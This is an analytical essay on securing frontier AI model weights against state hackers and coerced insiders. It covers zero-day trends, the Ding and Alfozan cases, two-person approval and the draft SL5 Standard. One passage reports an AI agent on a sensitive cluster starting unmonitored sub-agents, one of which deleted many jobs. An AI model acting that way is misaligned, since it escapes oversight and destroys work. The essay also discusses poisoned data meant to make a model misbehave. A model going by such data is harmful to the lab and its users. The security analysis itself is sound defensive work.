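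AI developers have since gone further. In October, an unreleased Anthropic model combined flaws into five working attacks on major platforms in laboratory tests, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws* (2026). The flaws it reported now have patches. In November, The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (2026) described an OpenAI system that reproduced 1,724 flaws in Linux and produced 948 working exploits for $1.2 million, or under $1,300 each. Somebody had presumably already found the flaws it reproduced, so the result is mainly a warning to organizations that are slow to install updates.

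Attackers are using AI in the same way. In May, SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reported the first confirmed case, though the criminals' mistakes probably spoiled the attack. By November, according to *Cairn AI Framework Used in Autonomous Zero-Day Exploitation* (Paganini, 2026), Amazon had uncovered attacks on universities in which AI agents found a zero-day and took full control of a system without human guidance. The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026) linked the attacks to suspected Chinese hackers and noted that the software still had no patched release.

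### Finding flaws is faster than fixing them

The same models could make software much safer, if people can fix the flaws the models find. In Project Glasswing's first weeks, Anthropic and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox. But of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects, which often rely on volunteers, only 75 had patches. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

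The Schneier on Security blog post *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) called the lack of patches "weird" and criticized Anthropic for withholding details. Anthropic had offered some explanations: most of the reports were less than 90 days old, some software makers issue patches without announcing them, and maintainers were overloaded. The age of the reports should have mattered less by November, but only 629 of 5,087 reported flaws (12%) had patches by November 2, according to the program's public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

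VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives an even lower figure of 217 fixes out of 37,966 findings. That comparison is unfair to Anthropic because, according to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, the 217 leaves out many fixes that maintainers had published, and the 37,966 includes every suspected flaw the model flagged, before anyone had checked it. KIberblick notes that VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, but agrees that the burden falls on maintainers. On either count, most of the reported flaws remain open.

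VulnCheck also found that attackers had used only two of the 442 publicly cataloged flaws credited to Anthropic. That is mildly reassuring, although a top intelligence service would try to hide its use of any flaw.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

For the internet as a whole, attackers probably have the advantage for now. An attacker can use a flaw as soon as a model finds it and writes the exploit, but a defender has to confirm the flaw, write a fix that doesn't break anything, and get every user to install it. Anthropic expects that models will eventually help developers catch flaws before releasing software, which would favor defenders, but it describes the period before then as risky.

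A frontier AI developer is in a better position than most defenders because it can use its best models on its own systems before anyone else has access to them, and it doesn't have to wait for a volunteer to fix its code. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that Anthropic has done this on a large scale and has set up restricted computing clusters for sensitive models. Developers may also get some protection while they wait for other companies' patches. OpenAI and Cisco have released a tool that uses AI to block attacks on Linux systems before they are patched, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Cisco Unveil AI-Assisted Linux Security Tool to Block Exploits* (2026).

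The top intelligence services may gain less from AI-discovered zero-days than weaker attackers do, because they could already get zero-days. They may even lose some they already hold, since many companies searching the same software with similar models are more likely to find a flaw that a state has kept secret. The 5.7% yearly rediscovery rate from 2017 is therefore probably too low today, at least for popular software, though nobody has published a comparable new figure. States can respond by using AI to find replacements, including in obscure products that few defenders search.

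A developer that runs little software, searches all of it with the best available models and fixes what it finds could well become safer from zero-days than it was in 2024. A developer that depends on hundreds of outside products and waits for their makers to patch them is probably in more danger, even if it installs every patch the day it appears.

### Whether RAND's attacker classes still hold

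RAND defined its attacker classes by people, time and money, and AI has changed how much an attacker can do with each. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), a report on operations the company had disrupted, concludes that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between well-resourced state operations and individuals. Using Anthropic models weaker than Mythos, lone operators had sustained campaigns against many victims, which would have taken many skilled people a year earlier.

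Riley (2026) notes in *Anthropic says AI now lets lone operators run state-level hacking campaigns* that none of the intrusions relied on a new technique. The attackers used stolen credentials and unpatched devices throughout, weaknesses that routine controls address. However, one group, which included two undergraduates, produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month, though these may not all be real. Another group targeted about 30 AI companies in about four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model. Anthropic says that every attempt failed.

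Anthropic's conclusion deserves some caution because the company can describe only the misuse it detected, and it sells security tools. But Google has seen a similar change. Arghire (2026) reports in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* that state-linked groups and criminals are increasingly using teams of AI agents.

RAND's ranking of attacker classes still makes sense, because a state can use AI too, and no model gives an individual a state's insiders, intercepted communications or legal cover. But RAND's figures no longer describe what each class can do. At OpenAI's average cost, an OC2 attacker's $10,000 would pay for about eight exploits of known Linux flaws, though an individual might not get that price, since OpenAI was running its own models at scale. A developer that built its defenses to SL3 in 2024 should therefore test them again against what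 ten professionals with AI can do now.

AI could also let states run more operations. If AI agents take over much of the work that now occupies specialists, a state could attack developers it would previously have considered too unimportant to target.

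## Insiders who are coerced or recruited by a state

An intelligence service that lacks a usable zero-day can try to reach the weights through someone who already has access. Coerced insiders are the hardest case for a compliance regime because they may have passed every check honestly. Suppose an engineer with a clean record, good pay and no grievances learns that police in another country are holding their brother. The employer could not have foreseen this risk from the engineer's past.

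### Five kinds of insider

| Insider | What happens | What vetting before hiring can find |
|---|---|---|
| Careless | Makes a mistake, such as falling for phishing | Very little |
| Malicious | Steals for personal reasons, such as money or resentment | Past dishonesty or serious debts, but not a motive that develops later |
| Recruited | Joins honestly, then agrees to work for a state | Weaknesses a recruiter might use, but not the later agreement |
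| Planted | Takes the job on a state's behalf | A false identity or invented career, but much less if the person's record is real |
| Coerced | Acts for a state because of threats or pressure | Relatives or property within a state's reach, but not a threat that comes later |

Vetting works best against a planted insider with a false history, because the lie already exists when the employer checks. Coercion is the hardest threat to screen for, since it can begin years after hiring and doesn't depend on bad character. An employer can ask about relatives abroad, but many honest people have them, and the employer can't tell from the answer which few a state will threaten.

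Even a good screening method can flag mostly innocent people when very few employees are foreign agents. Suppose a developer has 2,000 employees, two of whom work for a foreign state, and its method flags 80% of agents and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. On average it will flag 1.6 agents and about 100 innocent people, so fewer than 2 in 100 of those flagged will be agents. The developer can't reasonably dismiss everyone flagged, so it can only investigate them further, and most of that effort will be spent on innocent people.

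### What the catalog's controls do about coercion

Under SP 800-53's personnel screening control, an organization checks people before giving them access and rechecks them on a schedule it chooses. Rechecking might uncover sudden wealth, but a state can coerce an employee with threats instead of money. SP 800-53 also includes an insider-threat program, in which a team drawn from several departments watches for warning signs and handles incidents. A coerced employee may seem anxious or keep odd hours, but these signs may also come from ordinary personal stress, such as a divorce.

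Other controls work without anyone knowing who is under pressure. Under least privilege, a state gains little by threatening an engineer who can't read the weights. Separation of duties splits a sensitive task so that the administrator who grants access can't also erase the record of it. A coerced administrator could still help with a theft. A colleague could discover this later from the record, which would help an investigation but come too late to recover the copy. Dual authorization can block the copying, but no NIST baseline requires it.

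Limiting what any one person can do helps a good deal against coercion, while vetting people does little.

A developer can also let employees report threats in confidence without losing their jobs. Coerced employees usually don't want to go through with the theft, so some will come forward. The developer can then remove their access and call the authorities. But it can't protect a relative in a foreign prison, so an employee may reasonably decide that staying silent is safer.

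### Linwei Ding at Google

The best-documented insider case at an AI company is that of Linwei Ding, a Chinese national who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), Ding uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account between May 21, 2022, and May 2, 2023. The files described the chips and software that Google uses to train and run large AI models. Less than a month after the first upload, the head of a Beijing startup emailed him about a job as its chief technology officer, at about $14,800 a month. Ding later founded his own company in China.

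Google already had many of the controls a catalog recommends. It limited access to these secrets to people whose jobs involved them, logged file transfers, and used software and human analysts to look for suspicious activity. Least privilege didn't stop Ding because his job required the access. In December 2023, Google noticed a later upload within about six days, and Ding signed a statement that he had deleted the material. Google found the earlier uploads only around December 29, after learning that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as a chief executive. By then, 19 months had passed since the first upload, and he had resigned and booked a one-way flight to Beijing.

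A grand jury first indicted Ding in March 2024 on four counts of trade-secret theft (Department of Justice, *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*). The 2025 indictment raised the charges to seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which requires the thief to intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government. A jury convicted him on all 14 counts in January 2026 (Department of Justice, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*).

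In August, however, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage convictions, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported. On September 1 he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). Ding is appealing, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

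On the findings behind his acquittal of economic espionage, Ding was a malicious insider acting for himself, so his case is not evidence that states recruit or coerce AI staff. Chhabria had ruled earlier that the espionage law doesn't require a foreign government to have sponsored the theft, as Courthouse News reported, but he still found the evidence insufficient. In the ruling, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), he saw no indication that Ding's colleagues in China "were affiliated with the government". The evidence suggested only that Ding had come to want to make money from that government.

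The ex-Google engineer's case is better evidence about detection. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes a description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", yet Google, one of the world's most capable technology companies, took 19 months to find it. An insider guided by a professional intelligence service would presumably be harder to catch. The case is less applicable to the theft of model weights, which are far larger than 1,000 documents.

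### The recording device at OpenAI

In October 2026, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) alleges that he hid an audio recorder in an executive conference room he had no authority to use. OpenAI found the device about two days after it was installed. *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the company has seen no sign that he improperly accessed or took weights, source code or customer data.

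Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to a single count of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026). Whether any state was involved is disputed. Prosecutors allege that a member of the Saudi royal family was recruiting him for a job on an AI initiative at home, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Accused of Bugging Executive Conference Room Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026). They also allege that a Saudi military official bought plane tickets for Alfozan's wife and son, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026). The defense says the official is the wife's brother-in-law.

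In November a judge allowed Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond. The defense said in its motion that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as a Saudi agent, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). Prosecutors replied that the defense was wrong to presume the investigation was complete.

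Whatever the verdict, limiting access to the weights to a few people does not protect what executives discuss in meetings. The device's quick discovery also suggests that an alert company can detect spying in much less than 19 months, although finding a hidden device is a different problem from catching an engineer who reads files the job requires.

Nobody has proved coercion in either case, and there seems to be no confirmed public case of a state coercing an AI company's employee into stealing weights. The argument has to rely on how states have pursued other secrets and on reasoning about what they could do.

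### Spies in the US government

Katherine Herbig's *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (2008), written for the Defense Department, covers 173 people who spied or tried to spy between 1947 and 2007. Of those who began after 1990, about two-thirds volunteered, 80% received no payment, and 37% had no security clearance. Divided loyalties had become a more common motive, while coercion was rare among the known motives.

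That is some evidence against treating the coerced insider as the main danger, but it is weaker than it looks because clearance investigators may reject applicants whose relatives a foreign government could pressure. People who hold clearances are therefore harder to coerce than the average employee of an AI company, which does no comparable screening. The study also includes only identified spies.

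Government vetting doesn't reliably catch people who change after they are cleared. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, sold secrets to Moscow from 1985 until the FBI arrested him in 1994, and passed two polygraph tests during that time.

States still offer money. In October 2026, a US court sentenced two men linked to Chinese intelligence to 30 months each in a case involving attempts to recruit US military personnel. EconoTimes' *Two Men Sentenced to 30 Months in U.S. China Intelligence Case* (2026) mentions a $10,000 cash drop and a planned payment of about $20,000. Such sums probably wouldn't tempt a well-paid AI researcher, so a state might offer a senior job or use threats. Job offers are a poor warning sign because they are legal and very common in the AI industry.

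### Requiring a second person

Defenders of the catalog can reply that a developer doesn't need to know who is loyal. If exporting the weights takes two people, a state that has coerced one of them must also coerce, recruit or fool another. Anyone the state approaches might go to the FBI. A short access list also gives the state fewer people to target.

Suppose each person with access has a 1% chance of coming under a state's control in a given year, independently of the others. The real figure is unknown, and 1% is only for illustration. The chance that the state controls enough people to export the weights is then:

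| People on the access list | One person can export | Two people must approve |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 87% | 60% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.4% |

With 200 people on the list, for example, the chance that the state controls at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. Under these assumptions, cutting the list to 10 people reduces the risk more than adding a second approver, and doing both reduces it about 200-fold.

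The real benefit is smaller because a state picks its targets. Once it knows it needs two of ten people, it can study all ten and target the two with the most to lose. Its chances of controlling each person are then no longer independent, much as two security barriers that share a flaw can fail together. But a state still has to take more risks to control two people than one, and requiring two people adds little work when the weights are rarely exported.

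### Where the two-person rule gives way

Requiring a second person to approve exports can fail even when that person isn't a conspirator, because people approve requests from colleagues they trust, especially when they are busy. In the Ding case, the Department of Justice says another employee helped make it look as though Ding was at his Google office while he was in China. The indictment doesn't say this person knew about the thefts. A developer can make such favors less likely by choosing approvers from another team and requiring them to check each export against a written reason.

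Administrators are a harder problem because the people who maintain the system that enforces an approval rule can also remove the rule. In 2013, Edward Snowden, a contractor who administered systems for the US National Security Agency, copied a large number of classified documents and left the country. The agency then announced a two-person rule for its administrators. A developer can also require two people for any change to its approval system, but this requirement has to cover every system that could be used to bypass the approval rule, including backups and the machines that run the model.

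Using contractors gives access to people the developer didn't choose. Under SP 800-53, organizations set security requirements for outside staff and monitor compliance, but the contractor usually does the hiring and vetting. A cloud provider's engineers may also have access without appearing on the developer's list of insiders. For example, Microsoft's security plan for its government cloud left out its engineers in China.

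Limiting access to a short list of people also protects weights much better than it protects knowledge. Many researchers and engineers have to know a model's architecture, as RAND points out, and two-person approval can't stop them from describing it to someone or taking what they remember to their next job.

The premise that top services can get around the listed protections therefore holds well for vetting and for know-how, but less well for the weights if a developer goes beyond the baselines and ensures that very few people, counting administrators, can copy them.

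### What a private employer may ask and monitor

Governments vet people with tools that companies lack, such as intelligence files and the legal power to obtain private messages. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from using lie detectors to screen staff, with narrow exceptions. This restriction may matter little, since Aldrich Ames passed CIA polygraph tests while spying for the Soviet Union. California, where several leading AI companies are based, also generally forbids employers from demanding the logins to workers' personal social media accounts.

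US employers have broad freedom to monitor their own computers and buildings, particularly if they tell staff in advance. European privacy law is stricter and requires monitoring to be proportionate. Neither US nor European law gives a company access to an employee's private phone, where a foreign government's threat or offer is likely to arrive. In the OpenAI case, prosecutors cite WhatsApp messages sent throughout 2025 and 2026 that the company would have had no right to read.

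The strictest published proposal, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), sets out five tiers of vetting and monitoring as the closest a private company can get to government clearances, but leaves open whether private vetting can ever be enough. A government could lend its investigators or share warnings about particular people. That would probably catch more recruited and planted insiders, but it would also give the government influence over whom a private laboratory employs.

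Close monitoring raises ethical problems even where the law allows it. Questions about a person's family, debts and travel are intrusive, and almost everyone who answers them will be innocent. Heavy surveillance may also make a threatened employee less willing to ask for help. Such measures are much easier to justify for the ten people who can export the weights than for the whole company.

### Screening by nationality

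Alfozan's arrest revived a dispute about whether AI companies should employ foreign nationals. Palmer Luckey, who runs the weapons maker Anduril, and the investor Shaun Maguire are prominent supporters of hiring US citizens, and Maguire accused Silicon Valley of "maximum naivete toward foreign tradecraft", according to Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026). In March, the Pentagon's chief technology officer said his department's concerns about Anthropic included its reliance on staff with ties to China.

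The security argument has some merit. A government can threaten people within its borders much more easily than people elsewhere, so an employee whose parents live under an authoritarian government is easier to coerce than one whose parents live in the United States. Herbig found that Americans who began spying after 1990 were more likely than earlier spies to be naturalized citizens and to have foreign ties. SP 800-53 includes an optional enhancement for verifying that people with access to certain information meet citizenship requirements.

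But citizenship is a crude measure of exposure to coercion. A US citizen can have a brother in Shanghai or Riyadh, and a foreign national may have no close family left at home. A citizens-only policy also does nothing about the many spies who volunteer for reasons unrelated to relatives abroad.

Prosecutions may also give a distorted picture of who steals secrets. In April 2025, Ding's judge said he couldn't "shake the feeling" that prosecutors wouldn't have brought the case if it had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. If investigators look harder at people from certain countries, they will find more thieves from those countries, even if people from other countries steal at the same rate.

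US companies would lose a lot of talent if they turned away foreign researchers. Katrina Mulligan, a senior member of OpenAI's national security team, said in April 2026 that only half of the world's top 300 AI researchers were American, and called foreign hires a "national strategic asset". Some of the researchers turned away would work for foreign rivals, possibly in the countries that the policy was meant to guard against.

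US law also restricts such policies. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids employers from discriminating by national origin, and the Immigration and Nationality Act generally forbids them from preferring citizens over most permanent residents and refugees. Both make exceptions for certain official requirements, such as those in a statute or executive order, but not for a company's own concern about spies.

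A company-wide nationality rule would therefore exclude many honest researchers to stop very few spies. A developer could instead ask everyone who can export the weights the same questions about pressure from any foreign government, and avoid pairing approvers whom the same state could threaten. These measures would still burden immigrants more than others, and a rejected candidate might challenge them in court, but they would affect perhaps ten jobs instead of thousands.

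## Whether a stricter standard can stop a top intelligence service

A defender of control catalogs can accept the points above about zero-days and coerced employees but still reject the second premise, that top intelligence services can get past the listed protections. NIST never designed its baselines to stop such services, and a catalog written for that purpose might succeed. The most serious attempt so far is the SL5 Standard, which Thiergart and colleagues released as a preliminary draft in March 2026.

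### What the SL5 Standard requires

The SL5 Task Force wrote the draft. The nonprofit began in March 2025 and draws on security staff from AI companies, data-center operators and government. It wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. It wrote the standard as an overlay on SP 800-53 so that organizations already using that catalog could adopt it easily. Version 0.1 covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips. Most controls in existing high-security baselines would also apply.

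The task force's draft is intended mainly for a laboratory that is close to automating AI research. Such a laboratory would get more value from running its best model internally than from selling access to it, so it could cut the model off from the internet. That is an easier problem than protecting a model that interacts with the internet, which RAND judged infeasible in 2024. The draft is much less helpful to a company that wants to keep selling its best model.

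Under the standard, everything that handles a protected model runs on a network with no outside connections. That network contains smaller isolated areas called weight enclaves, and only machines in an enclave can read the weights. Each enclave occupies a single building and runs only software that the developer has tested and cryptographically signed. Researchers elsewhere on the network can send inputs to the model and receive its outputs.

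The chips that run the model, called accelerators, must keep the weights hidden even from the servers that contain them. Data must be encrypted when it reaches the chip, and the chip must encrypt it again before it leaves. Current products don't fully do this. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, memory isolation depends on the server's main processor. Chipmakers also generally don't design commercial chips to resist physical attack. They have to build such features in before they finalize a design, so a developer that wants them in 2029 has to start negotiating years earlier.

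The secure rooms follow US rules for facilities that hold intelligence secrets. They have no wireless devices and, where safety codes allow, no windows. Racks that hold the weights must weaken electromagnetic signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power, because a capable spy can extract information from the signals a computer emits.

For equipment, the draft relies mostly on NIST's existing supply-chain guidance, which includes lists of approved manufacturers and contract terms that bind subcontractors. Developers would also test a sample of accelerators before accepting them. Like an assessor's sample of servers, this would probably miss a few tampered chips.

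All employees fall into one of five tiers and fill in a disclosure form modeled on the one for US government clearances. The company rechecks people in the lowest tier every 18 months and those in the highest, the custodians of the weights, every 13 months. Only custodians may enter the secure rooms without an escort, and at least two must enter together. The standard also includes dual authorization, which the NIST baselines leave out, and at least one custodian must help approve any operation on the weights.

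### Measures that work after a break-in

Most of these measures are meant to keep intruders out, but some are meant to protect the weights even after an intruder has exploited an unknown flaw or gained an employee's help.

| Measure | What it should still prevent | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| No outside network connection | Control of the intruder's software over the internet | Nobody carrying data or equipment across the gap |
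| Physical limit on data leaving an enclave | Fast copying of the weights over the network | A low enough limit, and control of portable drives |
| Accelerators closed to their servers | Reading the weights by taking over a server | Sound chip design and firmware (the chip's built-in software) |
| Two encryption devices from different suppliers | Reading traffic between sites after one device fails | Suppliers that don't share a flawed component |
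| Two-person approval | Theft by one coerced employee | Administrators who can't switch the rule off |

The limit on outbound data is probably the best idea in the draft. Hardware restricts how fast data can leave an enclave, and Thiergart and colleagues call this a "hard cap" that applies even if every other defense fails and nobody notices the attack.

Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. An ordinary office connection of one billion bits per second could carry them out in about four and a half hours. At 100,000 bits per second, the same copy would take:

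16,000,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 160,000,000 seconds, or about 5 years

The slower link can still carry about 2,000 words per second, which is plenty for a team of researchers asking questions. If the thief used only a tenth of the link to avoid attention, the copy would take 50 years. The defense doesn't depend on knowing which flaw the thief used to get in. A zero-day in the device that enforces the limit could still defeat it, but a device that does one simple job has far less code to search for flaws than an operating system.

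The calculation changes if the laboratory automates its research, as the task force expects. Ten thousand AI agents each sending out 20 words per second would need a link 100 times faster, and a thief who took over that link could copy the weights in under three weeks. The draft acknowledges that the limit works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave. It suggests removing the model's reasoning from its answers, or sending out only high-level plans for less capable models to carry out. Both would reduce traffic but restrict how the laboratory can use its best model.

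A developer would also have to base the limit on the size of the smallest copy worth stealing. If a reduced copy a quarter of the size were still valuable, stealing it would take about 15 months instead of the 5 years in the example. The limit does almost nothing to protect algorithmic insights, because a document describing a new training method would pass through in seconds.

### What the task force leaves open

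Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is enough, so they present dual authorization partly as a way to compensate. They say they haven't settled how to screen staff who aren't US citizens, or how much monitoring is feasible under strict state privacy laws such as California's and Illinois's.

A second problem is adversarial data, which is material designed to make a model misbehave when the model learns from it or reads it. A disconnected laboratory still needs new data from outside. The standard would hold that data in a separate staging area until software had screened it and people had reviewed what the software flagged. But the paper concedes that the best available detection isn't good enough against sophisticated attackers and that the full solution needs a research breakthrough. A state that couldn't reach the network might therefore still influence a model inside it,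 and perhaps sabotage the laboratory's research. The outbound limit would at least slow any theft of the weights that followed.

The task force also doesn't know whether anyone can secure a long-distance link against a major state, even with several encryption devices in a row. The wider network may connect a data center to offices in another city, so an insecure link could expose research and model outputs, though not directly the weights. If no one can secure these links, laboratories would have to carry large amounts of data on encrypted drives. Couriers and drives would then become targets, and the protection would again depend partly on people.

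### What it would take to show that the standard works

The draft describes SL5 as security that "could plausibly thwart" the top operations of the most capable states (OC5). A developer could meet that wording with a convincing argument and no evidence that an attack had failed. The cautious wording is reasonable, since nobody outside a few governments can list an OC5 attacker's methods, but it is a poor basis for telling the public that a model is safe.

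The draft also leaves developers some of the freedom that weakens SP 800-53. It doesn't yet specify how low the outbound limit must be, or how often a developer must test whether data can escape. A developer could set a high limit, test rarely, and still claim to comply. Its own chief security officer or site security manager would accredit the secure rooms, and the task force itself asks whether such self-certification provides real assurance. FedRAMP at least requires a separate assessor, though the cloud company pays for it.

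Some of the claims are testable. An independent engineer can measure an enclave's maximum outbound data rate without knowing anything about the attacker, and a developer can keep a running total of the data that has left. At 100,000 bits per second, at most about 0.4 terabytes can leave in a year, so the developer can firmly rule out afterward that a complete 2-terabyte copy went out over that link in that time, which few other security measures allow.

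Other claims are much harder to test. To show that its accelerators, staff and suppliers could withstand an OC5 operation, a developer would need to explain, for each route to the weights, which barrier would remain if another failed. Outsiders would have to check the explanation, and people with a state's skills and an employee's access would have to try to disprove it. Even then, no test will match a full OC5 operation, so the results could reasonably support, at most, an estimate of how much time and money a theft would take.

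### Where OpenAI and Anthropic are now

Leading companies are far from SL5. On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, according to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (2026). The ratings came from two unnamed people familiar with the matter, and Reuters couldn't verify them. Brianna Rosen, a former White House national security official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that neither was "even fully at Rand SL-3".

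Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. That is a fair objection to a precise rating, because an outsider can't easily tell whether a company requires two people to approve an export, or whether its administrators can override the rule. The company's security could be better or worse than its rating.

But the objection matters only to whether Anthropic meets SL3. On state attackers, Anthropic largely agrees with its critics. It published a Risk Report on August 14, covering the period to July 15, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) notes. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary that covers the appendix on weight security, Anthropic designed its current protections, called ASL-3, to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate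 spies. Anthropic puts sophisticated insiders and states that combine new zero-days out of scope, and says that no frontier developer, itself included, can yet stop them.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists controls against weight theft among the ASL-3 protections. The relevant danger there is that individuals or small groups with limited resources could use a model to make chemical or biological weapons. Security against criminals is a sensible way to keep a model from such people, so the choice of scope is reasonable. It is less adequate if a state might steal the model and then use it for its own purposes or lose control of its copy.

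The August appendix lists ten controls, including limits on outbound data, two-person approval for access to the weights, and a rule that only approved programs can run. All three have counterparts in the SL5 Standard. Their strength depends on details such as whether hardware or ordinary software enforces the outbound limit. Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six. Redaction denies attackers useful information but also prevents outsiders from judging the controls. The blogger thezvi (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust that oversees Anthropic could have requested an external review of the August report but didn't.

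One incident in the August report suggests how hard it is to apply a control everywhere. An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Automated monitoring covered neither the employee's AI use nor the further agents that this agent started, and one of those agents deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out because of the deletions, which a spy would have taken care to avoid. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the agents, but its monitoring still doesn't cover everyone's use of sensitive clusters.

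Two other accounts describe the industry similarly. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier companies at roughly SL3 and cites a 2023 incident in which a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messages. In September 2026, CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) covered a break-in by researchers from Hacktron, a small security firm in India. The break-in was part of a bug-hunting program, according to Rao's *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (2026). Breaking into part of a company is much easier than copying its weights, and inviting researchers to try is good practice. Still, a few people at a small firm got in with far fewer resources than an OC4 operation would have, let alone an OC5 one.

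Anthropic expects protecting its model weights to get harder. It is adding computing power from several providers whose security varies, and its models are improving faster than its defenses. It also expects stealing the weights to become more attractive by comparison as it makes distillation and anonymous access more difficult.

### The cost to research speed

In Mehta's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026), Rosen argues that to close the gap, companies would have to isolate their systems, control their suppliers more tightly and let fewer employees see sensitive information. These measures could slow the development of new models. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) likewise warns that stronger security could cost the companies dearly. Nobody seems to have published a good estimate of the delay.

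The SL5 Standard suggests where the delay would come from. Researchers couldn't write and run code interactively inside an enclave, because the developer would have to test and sign every program first. If testing and signing took half a day, an engineer who now tries ten small changes one after another in a day could try only two. The rule would also slow some safety research, since people who study a model's inner workings need direct access to the weights. The draft allows faster experiments on the wider network, in confined environments that can't read the weights.

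The standard could be more disruptive for large training runs. Companies sometimes split one run across several sites, which have to exchange updates during training. Because the standard forbids network connections between enclaves, the sites would have to exchange large updates on physical drives, perhaps once a day. Thiergart and colleagues accept that training across several sites may be infeasible under this rule.

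A company that accepted these delays alone could fall behind competitors that didn't. Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's 2024 report, makes this point in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* and adds that a developer bears only part of the harm from a theft. If a foreign state hid a back door in a model for use in a future war, for example, the developer's profits wouldn't suffer in peacetime. Companies therefore have less reason than the public to want SL5.

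### Whether a model in daily use can stay secret for years

Some RAND interviewees thought nothing could seriously hinder an OC5 operation, and there is a good argument for their view. Unlike a nuclear code, which can sit in a safe, weights are useful only when a computer is running them, and the accelerator has to decrypt them to run them. Thousands of chips may hold parts of the model at once, and engineers have to repair, replace and update the machines. The attacker needs to succeed only once, can wait for years, and may have tampered with equipment before it was delivered.

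The argument is weaker than it looks, because people can use a model daily without anyone being able to read its weights. The enclave design relies on keeping use separate from access to the weights. An attacker who takes over a researcher's account gets the model's answers but not its weights, and one who takes over a server still has to get past the accelerator and then move terabytes through a very low-bandwidth link. Any of these barriers could fail, but an attacker would have to overcome several different kinds, which is harder than finding several flaws in the same kind of software.

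How long the weights have to stay secret also matters. If a rival would take two years to build a comparable model anyway, keeping the weights safe for those two years provides most of the benefit that security can offer. The developer would still have to protect its next model, and an intruder who had spent those two years inside its suppliers might be better placed to steal it.

A stricter standard therefore has a reasonable chance of stopping many OC5 operations against a model that a laboratory keeps offline for its own research, though there is no proof that it would stop any particular one. The second premise still looks sound for a model that millions of people use over the internet and for the knowledge in researchers' heads.

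### What a government could add

Governments already have several of the missing pieces. Thiergart and colleagues mention stronger encryption devices available only to governments and their contractors, and a program of trusted chip suppliers closed to most private companies. According to Mehta, Rosen wants companies to receive classified threat assessments and specialist help. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks the companies could do a lot more on their own and "should frankly be required to".

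Nevo proposes a national sprint, led by the White House, to develop what SL5 requires. Defense researchers would work on rewriting vulnerable software and proving mathematically that critical programs behave as intended, which could remove whole classes of zero-days. The government would share anti-tampering technology it has so far kept to itself. It would also help screen employees, if necessary by changing employment law, and give staff a clear way to report threats from foreign states. Four times a year, US intelligence and military hackers would attack important AI systems using real zero-days, physical intrusion and insiders' credentials. A private testing firm couldn't legally or practically reproduce all of these attacks.

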